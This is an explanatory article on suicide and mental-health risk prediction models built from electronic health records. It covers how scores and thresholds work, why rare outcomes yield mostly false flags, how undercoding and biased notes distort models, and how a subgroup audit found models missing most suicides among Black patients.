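# Ethical risks of predictive models in mental health care: biased records, opaque scores and overreliance

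## What do these models predict, and what does a score mean?

Predictive models in mental health care are statistical formulas that use the information in a patient's file to estimate how likely an event is within a set period, most often a suicide attempt or a death by suicide. Clinicians usually see the result as a number, a risk band or an alert beside the patient's name. Most of the ethical argument about these models depends on what the result means, which in turn depends on how the model was built and how common the event is.

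Suicide models estimate the chance of an attempt or a death in the weeks or months after a visit. Other models estimate which psychiatric inpatients are likely to become aggressive, a use disputed in its own right. Models for childhood anxiety aim to identify children with undiagnosed anxiety disorders. In psychological therapy, models estimate who will recover and who will drop out. *Using Electronic Health Records to Facilitate Precision Psychiatry* (Oliver, Arribas and colleagues, 2024) also describes a calculator for the risk of developing psychosis and a model that predicts readmission to hospital in the year after a patient leaves a specialist psychosis service.

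### From record to score

An electronic health record is the digital file of a patient's care. Some of it is coded entries (diagnoses, prescriptions, laboratory results, admissions), which a computer can count directly. The rest is free text (clinical notes and letters), from which language-processing software can extract symptoms or substance use. Oliver and colleagues explain that these records appeal to model builders because the data already exist. Staff enter them during ordinary work, and they span years and cover patients too unwell to join a research study. However, sites record the same things differently and leave different gaps.

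Simon and colleagues (2018) show how researchers build a model from such files. Their large American study, *Predicting Suicide Attempts and Suicide Deaths Following Outpatient Visits*, used almost 20 million visits by about 3 million people in seven health systems. They counted visits rather than people because a person's risk changes over time. For each visit, they looked back up to five years for predictors: age, sex, race, insurance, past diagnoses, psychiatric medication, emergency and inpatient care, earlier suicide attempts and answers to a depression questionnaire. They turned each of these into yes-or-no indicators over overlapping periods, so that a depression diagnosis could count as present in the last 90 days, the last year or the last five years. Including combinations of indicators, they had 313 candidate predictors.

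They then looked forward 90 days for the label, the recorded outcome that a model is trained to predict. For an attempt, the label was an injury or poisoning diagnosis with a code for self-harm or undetermined intent. For a death, it was an entry in state mortality records. These labels are proxies for the events themselves. An attempt is missing from the data if the person survives and never seeks care, or if a clinician does not recognise the injury as self-harm.

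The researchers fitted the models to a random 65% of the visits and kept the other 35% to check the predictions against what had happened. They used LASSO, a form of regression that drops weak predictors by shrinking their weights to zero. The model for attempts after a visit to a mental health clinic kept 94 predictors, of which a depression diagnosis and a drug abuse diagnosis in the past five years had the largest weights. To score a new visit, a computer adds a constant to the weights of all the predictors that apply, then converts the sum *s* into the score, a probability between 0 and 1, with the formula 1 / (1 + e^−s).

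An even simpler model, described in *Validation of an Electronic Health Record–Based Suicide Risk Prediction Modeling Approach* (Barak-Corren, Castro and colleagues, 2020), gives every code in a patient's record a partial score based on how much more common that code was among patients who later attempted suicide than among those who did not. The patient's risk score is the running total of these partial scores.

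Before either formula can be used to flag patients for attention, the health system has to choose a threshold, the score above which a patient is flagged. No statistical procedure can settle that choice, because it requires weighing missed cases against false alarms.

### What one flag is worth

Four measures describe how a model performs at a given threshold. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the outcome whom the model flags. Specificity is the share of patients without the outcome whom the model does not flag, and the false positive rate is the share of those patients whom it does flag, so a specificity of 95% means a false positive rate of 5%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who go on to have the outcome. Where a model scores visits, as the American one does, these are all shares of visits.

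If a model with 40% sensitivity and 95% specificity screens 100,000 visits, 100 of which precede a suicide attempt, it flags 40 of those 100 and misses 60. It also wrongly flags 5% of the other 99,900 visits, or 4,995. Of the 5,035 flags, 40 are correct, which gives a positive predictive value of 0.8%, or about 1 in 126.

The same calculation is quicker with odds. Sensitivity divided by the false positive rate is 8 (40 / 5), and multiplying the odds of an attempt before the flag by 8 gives the odds after it. Odds of 1 to 999 become 8 to 999. The flag is informative about the patient, but an attempt remains very unlikely.

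Moving the threshold changes the balance between false flags and missed attempts, but most flags are still false. If a higher threshold flags only 1% of the visits without an attempt and sensitivity falls to 17%, the model makes 17 correct flags and 999 false ones, so about 1 flag in 60 is right, and it misses 83 attempts. If a lower threshold raises sensitivity to 80% with a false positive rate of 25%, about 1 flag in 313 is right. Simon and colleagues' results for visits to mental health clinics follow this pattern, though a larger share of flags was correct because attempts were more common there, at 0.62% of visits.

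| Visits flagged | Sensitivity for attempts | False positive rate | Positive predictive value, attempts | Positive predictive value, deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 16.8% | 0.9% | 10.4% | 0.62% |
| Top 5% | 43.7% | 4.8% | 5.4% | 0.26% |
| Top 10% | 58.3% | 9.7% | 3.6% | 0.17% |
| Top 25% | 79.2% | 24.8% | 2.0% | 0.08% |
| Top 50% | 92.1% | 50.0% | 1.1% | 0.05% |

The outcome's frequency matters at least as much. In a later set of some 25 million visits, *Complex modeling with detailed temporal predictors* (2023) found that 0.65% of mental health visits were followed by a suicide attempt within 90 days, and 0.023% by a suicide death. If the model from the worked example were used to predict these attempts, about 1 flag in 20 would be right. If it were used to predict the deaths, with its accuracy unchanged, about 1 in 540 would be right. Among people who have just left hospital after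 treatment for self-harm, around 16% harm themselves again within a year, and about six in ten of the same model's flags would be right. An accuracy figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the outcome, the population and the time window.

### Ranking patients and estimating their risk

Developers most often advertise the AUC, the probability that a model scores a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The American model reached 0.851 for attempts after mental health visits, so it ranked the visit followed by an attempt higher in about 85 of 100 such pairs. But each pair contains one case and one non-case, so the AUC does not reflect that non-cases outnumber cases by hundreds to one in a clinic. A model for suicide deaths can therefore have both an AUC above 0.85 and a positive predictive value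 of 0.26%.

Calibration is a separate property that measures how closely predicted risks match observed rates. Among the highest-scoring 0.5% of mental health visits, Simon and colleagues predicted that 13.0% would be followed by a suicide attempt, and 12.7% were. In the lowest-scoring half, both figures were 0.1%. A clinician could treat those predicted risks as roughly accurate, at least in the health systems that supplied the data.

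A model's scores may not match the actual risk in a population other than the one it was built on. Lagerberg, Yukhnenko and colleagues (2026), in *External validation, recalibration and updating of the OxSATS risk model for suicide*, applied a model built on Swedish registers to 16,130 people who had come to an Oxford hospital after self-harm. It ranked them by risk fairly well, with a concordance index (a measure similar to the AUC) of 0.73. But it predicted nearly twice as many suicides as the 106 that occurred within a year. Suicide after self-harm was rarer in the English data, which also lacked one predictor, current psychiatric medication. The researchers rescaled the formula, which brought the predicted number of deaths close to the observed number without changing the ranking. Without that step, an English patient's recorded risk would have been about double the true one, and a clinician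 might have responded with closer monitoring or a hospital stay that the patient did not need.

### Why health systems want the scores anyway

One reason to use predictive models is that asking patients about suicidal thoughts misses many who later die by suicide. The US veterans' health system uses the PHQ-9, a nine-item depression questionnaire whose last item asks how often in the past two weeks the patient has had thoughts of being better off dead or of self-harm. *Does Suicidal Ideation as Measured by the PHQ-9 Predict Suicide*, a study of the system's patients, found that those who answered "nearly every day" died by suicide at almost three times the rate of those who answered "not at all". But 72% of the suicides were among patients whose most recent answer was "not at all".

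The base rate again explains part of this, because most patients deny having suicidal thoughts, and even a low suicide rate among them adds up to most of the deaths. People also conceal such thoughts, or do not have them on the day they are asked. In *Clinically Based Suicide Prevention*, a Department of Veterans Affairs presentation, McCarthy lists the 72% figure among the difficulties that led the department towards prediction from records. Its programme now flags the 0.1% of patients with the highest predicted risk at each facility every month.

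Josselyn, Sawant and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating model generalizability for suicide attempt risk prediction* that 83% of people who die by suicide had a health care visit in the preceding year. *Clinical Note–Extracted Psychosocial Factors for Predicting Suicide Attempt Among ED Patients* (2026) reports that over half had one in the final month. Health care providers therefore see many of these people, and have their records, shortly before they die.

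The record-based score does fairly well compared with the questionnaire. In the seven health systems, the 6% of visits with the two most worrying answers to the item on suicidal thoughts accounted for about a third of later attempts and deaths. The 5% of visits with the highest scores accounted for almost half. Simon and colleagues concede that a positive predictive value of 5.4% would be inadequate for a diagnostic test, but they argue that a flag need only prompt a further conversation. The participating systems already recommended a structured risk assessment after questionnaire answers that imply a 2–3% chance of an attempt within 90 days, so a score that implies more than 5% seems to warrant the same. This is a good argument for a response that takes little effort and does no harm, but it weakens quickly as the response becomes more intrusive, because about 19 of every 20 flags at that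 threshold are not followed by a recorded attempt.

### How well can suicide be predicted now?

Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, pooled 53 studies. In cohort studies, which follow a population where the outcome occurs at its natural rate, the AUC was 0.69 for suicide and 0.80 for self-harm that led to hospital treatment. Sensitivity was 45% for suicide and 46% for self-harm, and specificity was 95% for both. At yearly rates of 0.7% for suicide and 2.1% for self-harm, these figures give positive predictive values of 6% and 17%. Case-control studies of self-harm reported a much higher AUC of 0.93 and a sensitivity of 82%, but they select cases and comparison patients separately, often in equal numbers, which tends to overstate accuracy. The reviewers conclude that the models are not accurate enough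 to screen patients or to decide who gets intensive treatment. They recommend a needs assessment and effective aftercare for every patient who comes to hospital after self-harm, whatever the score.

A second review, published a month later, is more encouraging. *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide* (Seyedsalehi, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) examined 167 models, whose median concordance index was 0.82, and found five that predicted well on patients from outside the original data. But researchers had tested only 14 of the models on outside patients and had checked calibration during development for only 15, and every development study had a high risk of bias.

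The two reviews disagree more about how to use a score than about the numbers. Spittal and colleagues judge the models by how well a threshold sorts patients into high and low risk, and used this way the models miss more than half of the cases. Seyedsalehi and colleagues report the counter-argument that services with too few places already have to ration them by risk, using clinicians' judgment alone, and that a tested estimate could make those decisions more consistent. The sceptics have the stronger case on sorting, because the events are too rare for any model with error rates like these to sort patients reliably. The case for using the score as a graded estimate of risk is stronger in principle, but it depends entirely on calibration, which developers have mostly not checked.

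More complex mathematics does not seem to improve prediction, according to *Complex modeling with detailed temporal predictors*. Different information might, since coded entries contain almost nothing about events such as a bereavement or a lost job. *Clinical Note–Extracted Psychosocial Factors* reports that adding psychosocial factors from clinical notes to a model for 4,661 emergency patients with suicidal thoughts significantly improved prediction, and that chronic stress was the strongest predictor.

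Records also capture timing badly. The additive model of Barak-Corren and colleagues detected 38% of first suicide attempts at 90% specificity, on average 2.1 years in advance. A warning that early identifies a vulnerable person, but a clinician can't tell from it which week to worry about. The psychologist Matthew Nock, a co-author of that study, has since tried to predict risk week by week.

Harvard FAS's *Harvard study predicts most suicide attempts a week in advance* (2026) describes a model that forecast 75% of suicide attempts in the week before they happened, and 87% of a wider category that also includes hospital admissions to prevent an attempt. Nock's team recruited more than 600 adults and adolescents who had just left emergency psychiatric treatment or an inpatient unit. A smartphone app offered them six short surveys a day for three months, then one a day for three more. Each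 survey had 20 sliding scales, three on suicidal urges, intent and the ability to resist, and 17 on moods. The team also used how long people took to open and finish a survey. Nearly 500 participants completed at least one full survey, and together they answered more than 77,000. Agitation was a much stronger signal than depression, and each extra point on the agitation scale went with an 11% higher likelihood of an attempt.

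Detecting 75% within a week is much higher than the 45% or so that record-based models detect over windows of a month to more than a year, but the figures are not directly comparable. The 75% comes from patients at very high risk who kept reporting on themselves, which most people in a health system's files will never do. The wider 87% figure should also be read with care, because an alert system allowed staff to intervene when somebody reported high intent, and some of the admissions may have followed from the same answers used to make the forecast.

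The larger problem is that the announcement gives a sensitivity but no false positive rate. Suppose, for illustration, that one patient-week in 200 ends in an attempt. At 75% sensitivity, fewer than 4 in 100 alarms would be correct if the false positive rate were 10%, compared with about 27 in 100 if it were 1%. False alarms at the higher rate would exhaust staff and patients, but a system with the lower rate might be well worth having.

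Better data can make a score less uncertain, but using scores in care carries three risks. The records may describe some patients' troubles less fully than others', and a model fitted to those records may repeat the gap in its scores. The clinician who acts on a score, the auditor who checks it and the patient it concerns may be unable to find out the reasons for it. Clinicians may also rely on the score too heavily, either by treating a flag as a confirmed finding or by feeling reassured when a patient in danger has not been flagged.

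## How do habits of recording care become errors in a model?

An act of self-harm appears in a model's training data only if someone recognises it, writes it down and enters the right code. Any of these steps can fail, and some fail more often for one group of patients than for another. This produces documentation bias, a systematic error in the data that arises when staff record events differently, or not at all, for different patients.

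As long as few of the records are false, the risk that a model learns for a group is the true risk multiplied by the chance that an event reaches the record:

recorded risk = true risk × chance of recording

If the chance of recording is the same for everyone, all scores are too low by the same factor, but the model still ranks patients in the right order. If the chance differs between patients, the ranking is wrong as well.

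### Two groups with the same risk

In a hypothetical example, two groups each contain 10,000 patients, of whom 1,000 harm themselves, so the true risk is 10% in both. Staff record 600 of the cases in the first group and 300 in the second. A model that can tell the groups apart learns a risk of 6% for the first and 3% for the second. If the health system sets its threshold at 5%, the model flags everyone in the first group and nobody in the second. It misses all 1,000 people who harm themselves in the second group, including the 300 whose self-harm staff recorded.

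An auditor who checks the model's calibration against the same records finds nothing wrong, because the predicted rates of 6% and 3% match the recorded rates. Comparing sensitivity would reveal a difference, since the model flags all 600 recorded cases in the first group and none of the 300 in the second. But the records also seem to justify that difference, because they omit 400 cases in the first group and 700 in the second, which makes the second group appear to be at half the risk.

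Real models use many predictors, so scores vary within each group, but the distortion is the same. To score 5%, a patient in the first group needs a true risk of 8.3% (5 / 0.6), and a patient in the second needs 16.7% (5 / 0.3). Removing group membership from the data doesn't fix this. If no other variable correlates with it, the model learns a risk of 4.5% for everyone and flags nobody. Usually other variables do correlate with it, such as the clinic a patient attends, the type of insurance or the number of past diagnoses, and the model learns the difference from them.

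### How much self-harm goes uncoded?

Some events are missing from the records because the patient never mentioned them. Some people stay quiet because of stigma or worries about confidentiality, and others have no clinician to tell. No analysis of the records can recover these cases.

Other events appear in the notes but have no diagnosis code, a gap known as undercoding. *Detecting Uncoded Self-Harm in Veterans' Electronic Health Records* (Kumar, Viszolay and colleagues, 2026) gives several reasons for it in the US veterans' health system. Coders must classify an injury or poisoning as an accident, self-harm, an assault or of undetermined intent, and they often choose "accident" when the notes are unclear. The system is funded per enrolled patient, not per service, so its hospitals have less reason to code everything. Clinicians get no required, standard training in the terms for self-harm.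 By contrast, disability benefits give staff and patients a reason to get post-traumatic stress disorder coded, and staff usually do code it once they have documented it.

To estimate how much self-harm the codes missed, the researchers took the records of 1,329,120 veterans, a random quarter of those with at least two years in the system between October 1999 and August 2019. Of these, 24,625 (1.85%) had a code for self-harm or a history of it. The researchers estimate that these veterans make up 23.4% of all those whose self-harm appears anywhere in their records (95% confidence interval 17.8% to 31.5%).

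The estimate comes from a technique called learning from positive and unlabelled data. An ordinary classifier needs examples of people who have harmed themselves and people who have not. The veterans' codes identify only the first group, because a patient without a code may still have a history of self-harm that nobody coded. A classifier that treats every uncoded patient as a negative example learns the chance that a patient has a code, which is lower than the chance that the patient has self-harmed.

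The simplest correction assumes that the coded cases are a random sample of all cases. The researcher trains a classifier to separate coded from uncoded patients and compares the two groups' scores. Uncoded patients who have harmed themselves should score like the coded ones, so the pattern of the coded patients' scores limits how many such people the uncoded group can contain. With that number, the researcher can scale up each patient's probability to match.

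Kumar and colleagues thought the coded patients were unlikely to be a random sample of patients who had self-harmed, because staff may be more likely to code some kinds of self-harm, such as a hanging, than others. Their algorithm, PULSNAR, therefore sorts the coded patients into clusters of similar cases, 14 in this study, and assumes random sampling only within each cluster. It estimates what share of the uncoded patients belongs with each cluster and adds up the shares. Because uncoded patients outnumbered coded ones by 53 to 1, the researchers drew many sets of uncoded patients, each about as large as the coded group, ran the procedure on each set and averaged the results.

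The algorithm used 1,302 of 159,049 available yes-or-no items about diagnoses, procedures and observations. The most informative was a code for poisoning by a drug or medicine. In some cases, that poisoning was probably the act of self-harm itself, coded without a record of intent.

This method estimated that 8.77% of the uncoded veterans had harmed themselves. The simpler assumption that coded cases are a random sample of all cases gave an estimate of 1.65%. Because the two estimates differed more than fivefold, the researchers needed a check from outside the algorithm.

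The researchers sorted the uncoded veterans by estimated probability into steps of one percentage point and read one chart from each of 97 steps. Four reviewers searched the charts, which often ran to more than 500,000 lines, using keywords they had chosen with a psychiatrist, and then reviewed the evidence on every case with the psychiatrist. They found documented self-harm in 39 of the 97 charts. The sample was spread evenly over the probabilities, but most uncoded veterans have low ones, so the share who have harmed themselves can't be read off as 40%. The algorithm's probabilities for the 97 implied about 48 cases, so the researchers multiplied everybody's odds by the same factor, about 0.58, to bring the expected number down to 39. When they applied this correction to all uncoded veterans, 80,575 probable cases remained, or 6.18%. The 24,625 coded cases are 23.4% of all coded and probable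 cases combined.

The reliability of that figure depends on two assumptions: that within each cluster the chance of getting a code does not depend on the patient, and that a correction from 97 charts holds for 1.3 million people. The data cannot confirm the first. As for the second, the average estimated probability was under 9%, so most veterans were near the bottom of the scale, but only about two dozen of the charts came from below 25%. The algorithm is better at estimating a total than at identifying which veterans have harmed themselves. It ranked individuals poorly, with an AUC of 0.68 on the reviewed charts, although the researchers had not chosen those charts to test ranking.

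The definition was also broad. It covered self-harm at any time in life, including attempts before the person joined the system, and the reviewers' count of 39 included some people who had punched walls or doors. The veterans' system also records suicidal behaviour on a separate template, so staff may have known about self-harm that had no code. Even at the upper end of the interval, though, about two-thirds of veterans with documented self-harm would have no code for it. Missing codes affect a suicide model in two ways, because past self-harm is both one of its predictors and part of its label.

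### Codes that miss some children more than others

In *Detecting Pediatric Emergency Service Use for Suicide and Self-Harm*, Edgcomb, Saha and colleagues (2026) compared diagnosis codes with a review of the records from 3,828 mental health visits by children aged 6 to 17 to emergency departments in Southern California. Trained reviewers applied the same rules to each visit, with child psychiatrists settling disagreements, and found suicidal thoughts or self-harm in 46% of visits. Only 33.5% of visits had a diagnosis code for suicide or self-injury. This overall shortfall does not show that the codes treat groups differently.

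The researchers then tested how well a classifier could identify these visits from the codes and the recorded reason for coming. Its AUC was 0.90 for girls, 0.82 for boys, 0.75 for boys aged 6 to 12, and 0.57 for children with an intellectual disability, which is hardly better than chance. Edgcomb and colleagues suggest that such children often arrive with aggression or other disruptive behaviour and do not mention suicide straight away, and that clinicians tend to code the underlying condition, such as a behavioural disturbance in autism.

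Most of the missing information was elsewhere in the file. When the researchers added all the other structured data and a language model's analysis of the notes, the AUC rose to 0.98 overall, and the gap between the best and worst demographic groups shrank from 0.285 to 0.100. A developer who trains a suicide model on codes alone discards information that would have most helped the children whose cases were recorded worst.

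### Codes that are wrong or out of date

Codes can also record self-harm that did not happen. *A chart review process aided by natural language processing* (2025) reports that broad sets of codes for suicidal outcomes, which count any poisoning or overdose in any setting, were generally right less than 60% of the time. The best sets, which required particular combinations of codes from an emergency visit or a hospital stay, were right 74% to 92% of the time. These stricter sets include fewer false cases but leave out people who never reached a hospital.

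Some codes record a real attempt under the wrong date. Suppose a patient attempts suicide in March and a clinic enters the code again at a follow-up visit in May. If a model uses the March attempt to predict the May code, the prediction counts as correct even though the patient made no new attempt. Bentley, Madsen and colleagues (2024), in *Determining Distinct Suicide Attempts From Recurrent Electronic Health Record Codes*, warn that this largely unrecognised error may inflate the reported performance of suicide prediction models.

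Careful human labelling doesn't entirely remove the problem, because labelling rules are themselves a recording habit. *Transferable Self-Harm Surveillance from Emergency Department Triage Notes* (2026) describes a classifier that correctly identified overdoses with documented suicidal intent as self-harm, but these results counted as errors because they didn't match the reference labels. The labelling scheme put some overdoses in a separate alcohol and drug category if the patient scored below 9 on a standard scale of consciousness.

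Wrong labels distort the test as well as the model. How much they bias the AUC depends on how often each kind of labeling error occurs and how common the outcome is. A developer who corrects for the errors while fitting the model but tests it on uncorrected labels still gets a misleading AUC.

### Diagnoses that depend on access, and deaths that depend on a verdict

A patient needs an appointment before anyone can diagnose depression. Zhou and Geng (2026), in *Artificial intelligence as decision support for adolescent depression and anxiety*, point out that young people's records also reflect access to care, school referrals and how readily families seek help. A missing diagnosis may therefore mean either that a patient is healthy or that no one has assessed them. Zhou and Geng compare this problem with a general health care algorithm that measured need by past use of services and so underestimated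 the needs of Black patients.

Racial gaps in recorded treatment can remain even when patients have the same insurance. *Race/ethnicity and potential suicide misclassification* (Rockett, Wang and colleagues, 2010) cites a study of adults in one public insurance programme in Tennessee who had died by suicide or possible suicide. In the year before death, 51% of the white patients had used prescribed antidepressants, compared with 29% of the Black patients. The Tennessee researchers read this as indirect evidence of missed or untreated mood disorders, although they allowed that Black patients may have received more treatment without drugs. A model that used antidepressant prescriptions as a sign of illness would have rated the Black patients as healthier on average.

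Death records don't depend on a patient's willingness to talk, but an official still has to decide what the dead person intended. *Autopsy rates and the misclassification of suicide and accident deaths* explains that officials are especially prone to classify suicides as accidents, and that in drug deaths a finding of suicide relies heavily on a note, which is often absent. US deaths from drug poisoning rose by 125% between 2000 and 2013. Officials classified most of them as accidents or as undetermined, and many were probably suicides, according to *Variable Classification of Drug-Intoxication Suicides across US States*. *How many people die by suicide each year?* (Meda, Angelozzi and colleagues, 2025) pooled studies from several countries and estimated that official figures underreport suicide by 17.9% worldwide and 11.5% in high-income countries.

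Rockett and colleagues examined whose suicides are most likely to be missed, using 105,946 US deaths from 2003 to 2005 that officials had recorded as either suicide or injury of undetermined intent. Officials recorded the intent as undetermined for 25% of the Black people and 12% of the white people. After adjustment for age, sex, education, method and psychiatric history, the odds of an undetermined verdict were 2.38 times as high for Black people as for white people. They were 3.12 times as high for people whose death certificate mentioned no psychiatric condition as for those whose certificate did. In a separate analysis, 31% of white people who died by suicide had left a note, compared with 18% of Black people. The study does not cover deaths recorded as accidents, and some undetermined deaths really were accidents, so it measures the potential for misclassification, not its actual rate.

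The finding about psychiatric history is a problem for suicide models trained on official verdicts. If officials look for a psychiatric record before they call a death a suicide, suicides by people without one are labeled as other kinds of death. A model trained on those verdicts will underestimate the risk for people with thin psychiatric records, and testing it against the same verdicts won't reveal the error. This could contribute to racial gaps in suicide prediction, though nobody can tell how much from the verdicts alone. A broader label, such as Simon and colleagues' label for attempts, which includes injuries of undetermined intent, recovers some of the missed cases but also includes some accidents.

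### Notes about boys and girls

Free text avoids some of the problems with codes but introduces others, because clinicians write differently about different patients. An international team led by Julia Ive of University College London studied this in a model that identifies anxiety disorders from children's clinical notes, using records from Cincinnati Children's Hospital. According to the team's preprint, the training data covered 20,454 children in five age bands. Half had a diagnosis code for anxiety and half, matched by age and sex, did not.

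The model was weak, with 61% accuracy where guessing would give 50%. Averaged over the five bands, it missed 45% of the girls who had an anxiety diagnosis and 36% of the boys. Its false negative rate was therefore 9 percentage points higher for girls, or about a quarter higher in relative terms. False positive rates were about the same for both.

Notes about boys averaged about 540 words longer, on a total of around 4,000, and the team suspected that this helped explain the gap. The breakdown by age only partly supports that idea.

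| Age band | Extra words in boys' notes | Boys missed | Girls missed | Gap in points | Gap after removing uninformative sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 696 | 24% | 37% | 13 | 2 |
| 8 | 755 | 58% | 62% | 4 | 0 |
| 10 | 732 | 28% | 36% | 8 | 14 |
| 12 | 505 | 28% | 36% | 8 | 9 |
| 15 | 27 | 42% | 55% | 13 | 7 |

Differences in vocabulary fit the pattern better than differences in note length. At 15, boys' and girls' notes were almost equally long, yet the gap was as wide as at any age. Their notes had the fewest words in common in the youngest and oldest bands, where the gap was widest. One likely reason is that girls' notes came mostly from general, developmental and behavioural paediatrics, while boys' notes often came from specialist departments such as neurology and gastroenterology.

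The team tried two corrections to the text and retrained the model after each. The first removed the 20% of sentences that carried the least information, according to a score that gives more weight to distinctive words. The second replaced names and gendered pronouns with neutral forms. Removing the sentences reduced the average gap by 2.4 points, or 27%, whereas removing the same share at random had no consistent effect. Using neutral names and pronouns alone slightly increased the gap. The two corrections together reduced it by 2.2 points.

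However, a smaller gap does not always mean that the model misses fewer girls. In the youngest band, almost all of the narrowing after the first correction came from the model missing more boys, 34% instead of 24%. Over all five bands, the share of girls missed fell only from 45% to 42%, while false positives among boys rose from 37% to 44%. With both corrections, the model missed 49% of the girls and 42% of the boys, so it was fairer but found fewer anxious children of either sex. "Up to 27%" correctly describes the change in the gap, but it does not measure how many more girls would get help.

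*Communications Medicine* published the study on 5 March 2026. The hospital's summary, Cincinnati Children's *International Team Advances Fairer, More Accurate AI for Children with Anxiety* (2026), gives the same figures of about 500 words and up to 27%. But it refers to nearly 20,000 anxiety cases, whereas half of the children in the preprint's training data were controls without the diagnosis. It also says the gap was widest in adolescence, whereas in the preprint it was just as wide in the youngest age group.

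In both versions, a diagnosis code defined who had anxiety, so an anxious girl whom nobody had diagnosed counted as a healthy control, and a prediction that she didn't have anxiety was scored as correct. The measured gap could therefore be smaller or larger than the true one.

### Words that judge the patient

Notes can also differ in tone. *Stigmatizing Language in Gender-Expansive Patient Records* sorts stigmatizing language in hospital notes into four kinds: remarks that cast doubt on patients or call them difficult, remarks that patients failed to follow treatment, negative descriptions of behaviour, and references to patients by the wrong gender. Its examples include "Pt agitated" and "medication non-compliance".

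The main evidence on race is an analysis by Sun and colleagues, included in *Integrating equity, diversity, and inclusion throughout the lifecycle of artificial intelligence* (Wang, Emami and colleagues, 2025), a review of fairness in medical AI. Sun and colleagues searched the records of 18,459 patients at an urban academic medical centre for negative descriptors and found them more often in the notes of Black patients. Because this was a general medical population, the size of any such difference in psychiatric notes is unknown.

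The problem is probably harder in psychiatry. In a surgical note, "agitated" or "uncooperative" is mostly a comment on the patient, and a developer could delete it while losing little useful information. In a psychiatric note, the same word may describe a symptom. Agitation was among the strongest warning signs in Nock's smartphone study, where patients rated it themselves. If clinicians use the word more readily for Black patients, a model that includes it will overstate their risk, but removing it would discard a real signal. Incident records on psychiatric wards have the same problem, because staff decide which behaviour to write up as aggression.

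### When the record shows that somebody was already worried

Before entering a diagnosis, clinicians who suspect that a teenager is depressed often refer her to a specialist, prescribe a drug or ask her to come back sooner. A model with access to the referral and the prescription can then use them to predict the diagnosis. Zhou and Geng warn that such a model may predict what clinicians will document rather than whether a patient is ill.

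Such a model looks accurate when tested on past records but adds little in a clinic, because its predictions mostly repeat what clinicians already suspect. It is least useful for patients about whom nobody has worried yet. Zhou and Geng expect these to include young people with poor access to care, those who speak a minority language and those who mistrust health services. They argue this without measuring it, but the anxiety model shows signs of the same problem. The words that most influenced its confident predictions of anxiety included "therapist", "psychotherapy" and "psychology", and a child whose notes contain those words has probably already met someone who suspected a problem.

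### Which differences are real?

Some differences in the records are accurate. Anxiety becomes much more common among girls in adolescence, and some of the contrast between boys' and girls' notes reflects different symptoms. A model forced to give equal scores to groups whose risks differ would underestimate the risk of the higher-risk group.

Suicide among Black Americans is a good test of the counterargument. The official rate in 2003–2005 was 5.3 per 100,000, compared with 13.5 for white Americans, and Rockett and colleagues suggest that poor data might explain much of the gap. By their own counts, if every undetermined death were a suicide, the rates would rise to about 7.0 and 15.3, and the Black rate would still be less than half the white one. The gap would close only if a very large number of further suicides had been recorded as accidents or other causes of death. Some may have been,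 but part of the difference is probably real, and Rockett and colleagues mention stronger religious ties as a possible protection.

Researchers can separate a recording habit from a real difference between groups by measuring the outcome again, using a method that does not depend on the habit and is the same for every group. Edgcomb and colleagues did this for children's emergency visits. Their reviewers found suicidal thoughts or self-harm in 45% of visits by children under 13 and in 46% of visits by adolescents. If a model had learned from codes that such visits were much rarer among the younger children, it would have learned a recording habit, because the true rates were almost equal.

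Chart reviewers, however, can find only what a clinician asked about and wrote down. Interviews with a random sample of patients can also find cases missing from the records. In the two-group example, researchers who interviewed 500 people from each group would find about 50 in each who had harmed themselves. The records would show about 30 of the 50 in the first group and 15 of the 50 in the second. Researchers could use these recording rates, about 60% and 30%, to correct the scores. But people in one group may be less willing to tell a researcher about self-harm, just as they may be less willing to tell a doctor.

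A change in recording practice can also help reveal missed cases. When a clinic introduces a new screening question or template, the recorded rate of an illness may jump within weeks, much faster than the true rate usually changes. If it jumps mainly in one group, staff were probably missing more cases in that group before.

Some predictors, such as referrals, prescriptions and recent mental health visits, reflect a clinician's concern. A developer can remove them and see how far accuracy falls. A steep fall does not prove that the model was only copying clinicians, because sicker patients do get more referrals. Zhou and Geng therefore propose comparing the model with a few obvious predictors, such as recent symptoms, earlier episodes and the clinician's own judgment. If the model does no better than these, it probably adds little to what clinicians already know.

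## Do the models fail some groups of patients more than others?

Uneven records make it likely that a model will work less well for some groups of patients than for others. A subgroup audit measures the difference by comparing the model's errors across groups. In 2021, Yates Coley and colleagues at Kaiser Permanente, an American health care organisation, published what was probably the first audit of modern suicide prediction models by race and ethnicity. Two models that looked accurate overall missed at least nine in ten of the visits by Black patients that preceded a suicide.

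### What the Coley audit found

The researchers used data from 13,980,570 outpatient mental health visits by 1,433,543 people aged 13 or older in seven health systems from 2009 to 2017. The outcome was suicide within 90 days of a visit. There were 768 such deaths, which followed 3,143 visits because many of these people had several visits in their last months.

Coley and colleagues built both models, a LASSO regression and a random forest, on the visits of a random half of the patients and tested them on the visits of the other half. Both models could use race and ethnicity as predictors. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees and can pick up interactions, such as a past suicide attempt that signals more danger in one group than in another. The team expected the random forest to perform more evenly across groups, but it did not.

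| Race or ethnicity | Visits followed by suicide | Rate per 10,000 visits | AUC, regression | AUC, random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not recorded | 313 | 5.71 | 0.640 | 0.676 |
| Asian | 187 | 2.99 | 0.834 | 0.882 |
| White | 2,134 | 2.65 | 0.828 | 0.812 |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 21 | 2.18 | 0.599 | 0.642 |
| Hispanic | 392 | 1.18 | 0.855 | 0.831 |
| Black | 65 | 0.56 | 0.775 | 0.786 |

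The gaps in sensitivity were wider. When the models flagged the top 10% of visits, the regression caught 62.2% of the visits that preceded a suicide among white patients, 27.5% among patients with no recorded race and 10.0% among Black patients. The random forest caught 52.8%, 29.3% and 6.7%, respectively. When the models flagged only the top 5%, one caught nearly half of these visits among white patients and about 7% among Black, American Indian and Alaska Native patients. According to The Hospitalist, the other caught 41% among white patients, 3% among Black patients and 7% among American Indian and Alaska Native patients.

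### How a good AUC can hide this

An overall performance figure mostly reflects results for the largest group. White patients made 68% of the visits that preceded a suicide, and Black patients made 2%. If a model's sensitivity for Black patients fell from 60% to 10%, its overall sensitivity would fall by only about one percentage point.

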